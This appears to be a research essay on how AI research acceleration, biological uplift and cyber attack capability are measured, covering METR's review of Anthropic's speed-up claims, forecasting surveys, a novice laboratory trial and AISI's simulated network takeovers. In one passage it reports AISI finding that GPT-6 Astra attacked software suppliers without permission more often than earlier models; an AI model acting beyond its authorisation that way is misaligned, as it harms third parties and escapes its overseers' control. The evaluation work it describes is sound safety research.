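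Mowshowitz infers that METR has a stronger case than the one it could publish. That is possible, but METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. The evidence may have persuaded most of the team without being enough to persuade a sceptic. About six weeks earlier, Cotra (2026) had argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement. METR's assessment is a considerable improvement on having only the company's word, but readers must still take a lot on trust about AI's share, and METR itself says that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

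### "Not yet" and 1.97

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, and Brinsa describes how the two differed. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, which the company thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up by a factor of 1.97.

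"Not yet by a factor of 2" is true of 1.97, but a reader of only the public report could easily have imagined 1.3 or 1.5. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is 1.5%, far too small for any measurement of AI progress to detect. METR's interval for the AECI slope, for example, runs from 1.5 to 2.8. An exact threshold is useful only if the measure is about as exact, and here the company could choose whether to report a result above or below the threshold.

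METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models Anthropic had on 15 July may plausibly have crossed the early warning threshold. METR still agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. The two findings are compatible because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger.

Over the following months Anthropic's public position moved towards METR's. In late September, according to Mowshowitz, the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5x or more. In early November Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the filing a company makes before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its assessment on 5 November. In an amended S-1 on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models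 and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

Because the policy counts expected progress, Anthropic didn't have to say whether 1.9 or 1.97 is close enough to 2. Basing a safety rule on forecasts also makes sense because a doubling may have been under way for a year by the time it is beyond dispute. But forecasts are even harder for outsiders to check than measurements, and Anthropic also redacted details of the forecasts.

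### Does a steeper index mean faster progress?

Suppose an index rises from 120 to 140 in two years, or 10 points a year, and then to 159 in the third year. The slope is now 1.9 times as steep. To conclude that *progress* is 1.9 times as fast, we have to assume that a point above 140 represents as much improvement as a point below it. If a point above 140 represents only half as much, progress hasn't sped up. If it represents one and a half times as much, progress is nearly three times as fast.

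Lewis argued that the Epoch index gets its equal steps from an assumed curve, and METR's alternative analyses suggest how much this matters in practice. When METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. In the example above, that is like letting a later point be worth anything from about 0.6 to 1.5 earlier ones. Most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well, so we can't tell from the scores which is right.

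Still, even the lowest estimate is above 1, so the evidence that Anthropic's models are improving faster on these tests is much stronger than the evidence that they are improving *twice* as fast. The policy depends on the claim that they are improving twice as fast. METR adds that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, which makes the problem worse because the choice of curve matters most when scores are near the maximum.

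METR's time horizons provide a rough second measure. The doubling time of 3.6 months that Faisal relayed in November implies progress about 1.2 times as fast as the 131 days METR had estimated for the period since 2023. This comparison covers all developers, and METR changed its tasks between the two estimates, so it can't refute the 1.9 for Anthropic. But anyone who measured "overall capabilities progress" by time horizons would have had much less reason to announce a doubling.

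Both yardsticks are also limited because they mostly use tasks with answers that can be checked. Epoch AI warned in its analysis of an earlier acceleration that tasks whose correctness is harder to verify may not have sped up as much. METR says something similar about its own assessment, but this qualification is easy to leave out. The summary in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) describes Anthropic as "developing its artificial intelligence systems around twice as quickly" as a year before and does not mention well-specified tasks.

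In research, implementing an experiment is often a well-specified task, while deciding which experiment is worth running usually isn't. METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human involvement, although researchers described "signs of life". If models have improved much more at implementation than at choosing research directions, a doubling on the index overstates how close they are to doing research alone.

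### Cotra's extrapolation

Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, thinks a 2x speed-up is larger than it sounds. Working backwards through the same four quantities, she argues that if better training methods have doubled the overall pace while training compute grows at its old rate, the methods must be improving more than twice as fast as before. She estimates 2.5 to 3 times as fast, and widens this to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it.

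She then assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally in finding better methods. Research progress then grows with the square root of labour, so the labour speed-up must be the square of the speed-up in methods, or about 4x to 9x. The table applies these steps to several estimates of the overall pace, assuming that methods used to provide half of all progress and that AI is responsible for the entire speed-up.

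| Overall pace | Where the figure comes from | Speed-up in methods | Speed-up in labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | Low figure that wouldn't surprise METR | 1.6x | 2.6x |
| 1.4x | Index with all developers | 1.8x | 3.2x |
| 1.7x | Lifland and colleagues' estimate of AI's part | 2.4x | 5.8x |
| 2x | METR's overall judgement | 3x | 9x |
| 3x | High figure that wouldn't surprise METR | 5x | 25x |

Squaring makes the result very sensitive to the first column. The estimates of overall pace that METR would find unsurprising imply speed-ups in labour ranging from modest (about what Kwa inferred from code in July) to hard to imagine.

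Cotra also adjusts for ideas getting harder to find. When progress speeds up, researchers use up the easy improvements faster, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more labour. The number of human researchers is still growing at roughly its old rate, so the rest has to come from AI. She thinks that after several months the labour speed-up may need to be around 10x. By this she means researchers working ten times as fast, an effect she thinks Anthropic probably couldn't have achieved by hiring any number of people.

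She observes that 10x is surprisingly close to the 12x that Anthropic's staff report. The agreement is only mild support, because the staff answered with emoji reactions in informal Slack polls, which METR treated as very loose evidence. The labour speed-up seems well worth measuring properly. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt calls it a particularly tractable point of disagreement and says that a figure much higher than he expects would substantially shorten his timelines. He suggests surveying employees who have thought carefully about the question, collecting other data, and correcting for low-value work that people do only because AI has made it easy.

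The extrapolation is based on a feedback loop in which better models speed up researchers, who then produce better models sooner. Cotra writes that if this compounds, the naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

A toy calculation, much simpler than her reasoning, shows what this depends on. Call the improvement Anthropic used to make in a year one "old year" of progress, and suppose the company now makes two old years per year.

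| Progress needed for the pace to double again | Time taken by successive doublings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Always one old year | 6 months, 3 months, 6 weeks, ... | The pace rises without limit within a year |
| Always two old years | 12 months, 6 months, 3 months, ... | The pace rises without limit within two years |
| One old year, then two, then four | 6 months, 6 months, 6 months, ... | The pace doubles every six months |

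All three rows start from METR's finding that the pace is 2x. They differ in how much a given improvement in the models speeds up research, and in whether this effect weakens over time. One measured speed-up isn't enough to determine either of these, and neither is the AECI slope, which is a single average over the past year.

Some evidence supports Cotra's view. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Forecasters have also been too cautious so far. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year, and METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial one.

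The best reason for doubt is that experiments may limit the pace of research. In Cotra's square-root formula, enough labour can always make up for a shortage of computing power. If labour is a poor substitute for computing power, faster researchers will increasingly wait for their experiments to finish. In the weak-links formula that Demirer and colleagues applied to software releases, even unlimited labour at one stage raises output by only 26%. AI research can't be that constrained if AI really has made progress 1.7 times as fast, but it could become so at 3x or 5x. Anthropic redacted the details of METR's analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell how far away such a limit might be.

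The next few models should help separate these possibilities. If the first row of the toy calculation were right, Anthropic's pace would be about four times the old one by the spring of 2027, a change that would be hard to miss whichever curve was used. If the acceleration was a lasting shift to a faster but steady pace, the slope that spring would still be about 1.9.

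## From capability scores to forecasts of biological and cyber risk

AI companies set thresholds for "dangerous capabilities" as well as for accelerated AI research. The most prominent concern biological weapons and attacks on computer networks. "Dangerous capability" sounds like a property of a model, but people use it for at least four things:

- **Capability** is what a model can do when someone sets it a task and removes its safeguards.
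- **Tendency** is what a model does without instructions to do it, such as attacking a system that nobody told it to attack.
- **Uplift** is how much better a person does with the model than without it.
- **Harm** is what follows in a world where suppliers, security teams and police are trying to prevent it.

Most tests measure only capability, so anyone forecasting harm has to estimate the other factors that affect it. A model could outscore every virologist on an exam and still be little help to a beginner in a laboratory.

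### An epidemic forecast that names a test score

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 study that tried to connect a test score to harm. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the probability of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that would kill more than 100,000 people. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%.

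The institute then asked how this risk would change in thirteen scenarios about AI. In one, AI had by early 2026 matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures the ability to fix experiments that have gone wrong. The median expert put the risk in that scenario at 1.5%, five times the original estimate. The superforecasters' answers were similar.

Most participants thought AI would not reach this score until after 2030. Working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, the institute found that OpenAI's o3 model had already reached it by April 2025. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review from September 2026, reports that the test's leading model answered 43.8% of the questions correctly, while virologists answering in their own specialities got 22.1% right.

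Because the question named a test and a group to beat, the institute could establish that the experts were wrong about the date by about five years or more. That error doesn't make the 1.5% wrong, because the experts forecast the date and the consequences separately.

We can also check whether the two estimates fit together. Let s be the probability that AI reaches the score by early 2026, and q the risk if it doesn't. Then

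0.3% = 1.5% × s + q × (1 − s)

Since q can't be negative, s can't be more than 20%. This is consistent with the late dates most participants gave, though the check is rough because both figures are medians. An expert who held these views and then learned of o3's score should have raised their estimate from 0.3% to about 1.5%, unless the news changed their mind about the connection between the score and the risk.

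### What the 1.5% takes for granted

The increase from 0.3% to 1.5% isn't an estimate of the effect of AI matching the virologists on its own. A participant who expected this to happen in 2032, and was asked to imagine it happening by early 2026, would conclude that AI was progressing much faster than they had thought. They would then expect models in 2028 to be far stronger in every way, which may be why they raised their estimate. To separate the effect of the match from that of faster progress, the institute could have added a scenario in which AI matched the virologists and then stopped improving.

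The answer also depends on private guesses about how many people would try to cause an epidemic, how much a high-scoring model would help them, and whether anything would stop them. The last guess can greatly change the forecast. In another scenario, where AI had enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median expert put the risk at 1.25%. The median fell to 0.4% if AI companies also made their safeguards hard to get round and the law required makers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. By this estimate, the two measures would remove about 90% of the added risk without any change in AI's capability.

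A later survey suggests that people may not apply their conditional forecasts once the condition comes true. Parry, Williams and colleagues describe the survey in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The institute ran it after August 2025, when o3 had already matched the virologists, and asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists about the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. The median was 0.3% again, although this question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. Perhaps the two groups differed because they were different people, or some respondents hadn't heard about o3. They may also have used such models and found them less alarming than the earlier group had imagined. Answers varied widely, with the middle half running from 0.005% to 1%.

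Waiting to see whether an epidemic happens won't settle which figure is better. A year without one is only 1.2% more likely if the annual risk is 0.3% than if it is 1.5%. The evidence would favour the lower figure by twenty to one only after nearly 250 such years. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, calls calibration against real outcomes a "key unresolved challenge" for such estimates.

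One response is to break the route from score to harm into smaller steps. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) has experts estimate each part of a scenario separately, such as the chance that a given step succeeds, for several levels of AI capability. Each estimate can then be criticized on its own, though it is still a guess. Because experts are scarce, researchers have also tried using language models to simulate them. In a model of ransomware attacks on small firms, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) found that simulated experts' probabilities stayed within 6% of the human ones on average. But the simulated experts sometimes estimated that AI would add less risk if it could do a *harder* task, which makes little sense. Agreement with human experts is also weak evidence of accuracy, since nobody knows how accurate the human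 experts are.

### Novices in a laboratory

Researchers can test one step, uplift, directly. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such experiment, which the nonprofit Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants had very little laboratory experience. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use the internet and the best language models, including o3, with safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet. For eight weeks, the participants worked without guidance on tasks that model parts of producing a virus.

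Parry and colleagues had asked their 77 forecasters to predict the share of each group that would complete all three core tasks.

| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Superforecasters' median | 16% | 8% |
| Virologists' median | 40% | 30% |
| Median of all forecasters | 27% | 12% |

The percentages represent four people and five people, so the difference between the groups means nothing. The result is also weaker evidence against uplift than it looks, because so few people finished that the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group did somewhat better on measures of partial progress. More of them reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and 69% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI multiplied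 success on a typical task by about 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

A model that beats virologists on a test can still do little for a beginner, because experts wrote the test questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. Some of the work also depends on manual skill and observation. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and people who used AI more did no better at growing cells. The effect is much larger when all the work is done on a computer. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, another study found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. "Uplift in biology" is therefore too loose a term to measure with a single number.

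The trial may also understate how useful AI would be outside it. METR (2026), some of whose staff worked on the trial, points out that a trial measures a model's ability combined with the participants' skill at using it. In this one, 40% of the AI group never showed a model a photograph of their work. The trial also tested only novices, and its models are now more than a year old. Trained biologists might get much more from the same models, but they are harder to recruit, and success in original research is harder to define.

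### What the trial did to the forecasts

Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. That is a small change for people who had expected AI to more than double novices' success, and it suggests they didn't think novices accounted for most of the risk.

Another of their answers supports this. Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a future trial in which 25% of the AI group succeeded and only 5% of the others. The median risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, so a fivefold uplift only slightly more than doubled the risk. Suppose that a share f of the risk comes from people like those in the trial, that AI multiplies their success by u, and that everything else stays the same. The total risk is then multiplied by

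1 + f(u − 1)

With u = 5 and a rise from 0.3% to 0.7%, f is one third. That seems plausible because the survey counted accidental releases as well as deliberate ones, and AI advice to beginners would have little effect on accidents at professional laboratories.

| Uplift for novices | Where the figure comes from | Implied risk in 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 1x | No effect | 0.30% |
| 1.4x | Trial's pooled estimate | 0.34% |
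| 2.6x | Upper end of its interval | 0.46% |
| 5x | Imaginary future trial | 0.70% |

None of these comes close to 1.5%. Novice uplift alone would produce that figure only if AI made novices 13 times as successful. The table shows how much of the 1.5% must have come from assumptions other than the uplift that o3 and other models of its time gave novices. It isn't a forecast, since it leaves out experts and everything that newer models can do.

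The forecasters expected 7% of an AI group to succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. There is some reason to doubt this slow increase, because the earlier group badly misjudged the date for the virology test. But it isn't clear whether these forecasts are too low or too high, since forecasters have underestimated AI's test scores and overestimated success in this laboratory trial.

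### A simulated company network

In cybersecurity, a model can carry out much of an attack itself, so capability leads to harm more directly than it does in biology. The UK's AISI measures this capability with "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model tries to take over. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended range, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

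AISI then built harder ranges. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the hardest, which has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra took over this range in all 12 of its attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 attempts it completed, and an unrelated fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

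Twelve successes out of twelve is strong evidence of a high success rate on this network. If the true rate were below 78%, this result would occur less than 5% of the time. The result is much weaker evidence about networks in general, because AISI ran the test 12 times on one network rather than once on each of 12. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists the other differences between the test and a real attack.

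| Condition of the test | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| No security team was watching | Whether defenders would notice the attack in time to stop it |
| The models' cyber safeguards were off | How often the public version would refuse, and how easily users could get round its refusals |
| A setup error gave extra starting access | Whether the models could have gained that access themselves |

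Turning the safeguards off was the right choice for measuring capability, since refusals would have hidden what the models can do. The missing defenders and the extra access, however, made the task easier than the one people worry about. AISI could measure their effect by fixing the error and repeating the test with a security team on duty.

The change since April is still large. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that AISI had expected the range to remain unsolved "for a lot longer". AISI had been underestimating progress for a while. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI cut its estimate of the doubling time for cyber time horizons from 8 months to 4.7 between November 2025 and February 2026. This raised the implied annual growth from 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold, and newer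 models were already ahead of the projections.

### When a cyber rating becomes "Critical"

OpenAI sorts dangerous capabilities into levels, with "Critical" above "High". It counts a model as Critical in cybersecurity if the model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems without human help. A model also counts as Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

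This is far more specific than "dangerous at hacking", but it would fail the clairvoyant's test because it leaves open how many systems count as "many" and whether an unmonitored network counts as "hardened". If such a network does count, the Zero Energy result fits the second route fairly well. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* bears more on the first route, because its evaluation uses real software and hardware. It reports that the model solved 39% of Irregular's hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the top tier, "Elite". Someone could accept both results and still disagree about the rating.

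In August 2026, before Astra's release, OpenAI wrote that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that by the time of the release, the company was treating Astra as its first model to reach the threshold. OpenAI had moved from describing a lack of reassuring evidence to describing the model itself. A company may sensibly take the same precautions in both cases, but a forecaster who predicted the date of the first "Critical" model would need to know which one counts.

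The rating also doesn't measure a model's tendency to attack without being told to, because AISI told the models in Zero Energy to attack. In a different set of simulations, AISI tested whether models would attack software suppliers without permission, and found that GPT-6 Astra did so more often than OpenAI's earlier models. A model could improve on one of these measures and get worse on the other, so a forecast of accidents caused by AI agents needs both.

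### Attacks outside the simulation

Harm has not risen in step with the scores. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that in September 2026 software makers were issuing patches at record rates, partly because AI was finding so many flaws, but nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

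Those attacks depended little on the kind of capability that Zero Energy tests. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports the agency's finding that the attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, often with cheap open models, and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. A forecaster who watched only the best model's score would have missed this, because the damage depended more on what a mediocre model costs and how many organisations had neglected basic security.

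The best models still matter. Cheap models may later gain their abilities, and good security practice would be less likely to prevent an attack that doesn't rely on a familiar weakness. The agency's officials also expect attackers to benefit more than defenders in the short term.

### Ruling a danger out and establishing it

A test that is good at showing a model is safe may be bad at showing it is dangerous. Suppose that, before any testing, there is a 10% chance that a model could give a novice serious help with a biological weapon. Evaluators can use a written exam or a laboratory trial. Suppose also that nearly every dangerous model would pass the exam, but so would many harmless ones, and that harmless models almost never pass the trial, but dangerous ones often fail it.

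| | Written exam | Laboratory trial |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a dangerous model passes | 99% | 50% |
| Chance that a harmless model passes | 60% | 1% |
| Probability of danger after a pass | 15% | 85% |
| Probability of danger after a fail | 0.3% | 5% |

Failing the exam nearly rules out the danger, but passing it barely changes the risk estimate. The trial is better for confirming the danger, since passing it comes close to establishing that the danger is real, while failing it cuts the original estimate only by half.

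METR describes how companies once relied on the exam side of this table. While models did worse than experts on biology benchmarks, their scores helped show that they were safe. Now that models beat experts on most of these benchmarks, evaluators learn very little from a high score, because harmless and dangerous models would both get one. Zero Energy was useful in the same way while models were failing it. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure was reassuring because nobody was defending the network, though only for the computing budget and software that AISI used. Two models have now passed, and evaluators will need a harder test to learn how they would do against a defended company.

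Small trials can't do what the exam used to do. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a trial in which novices had five hours to write a plan for a hypothetical laboratory task, with help from either Reflection's own Beam model or an existing one, Kimi K3. The difference between the models was not statistically significant, the sample was small, and one participant was a large outlier. The report concludes that neither model offers "material bio uplift", but a non-significant difference between them can't support that by itself, since both might help a great deal.

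Larger trials are slow and expensive. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year to prepare and run. Companies released four new frontier models during its eight weeks of laboratory work. METR suggests running such trials about every six months and using them to check how to interpret the quicker benchmarks. It also advises companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because safeguards can take months to develop.
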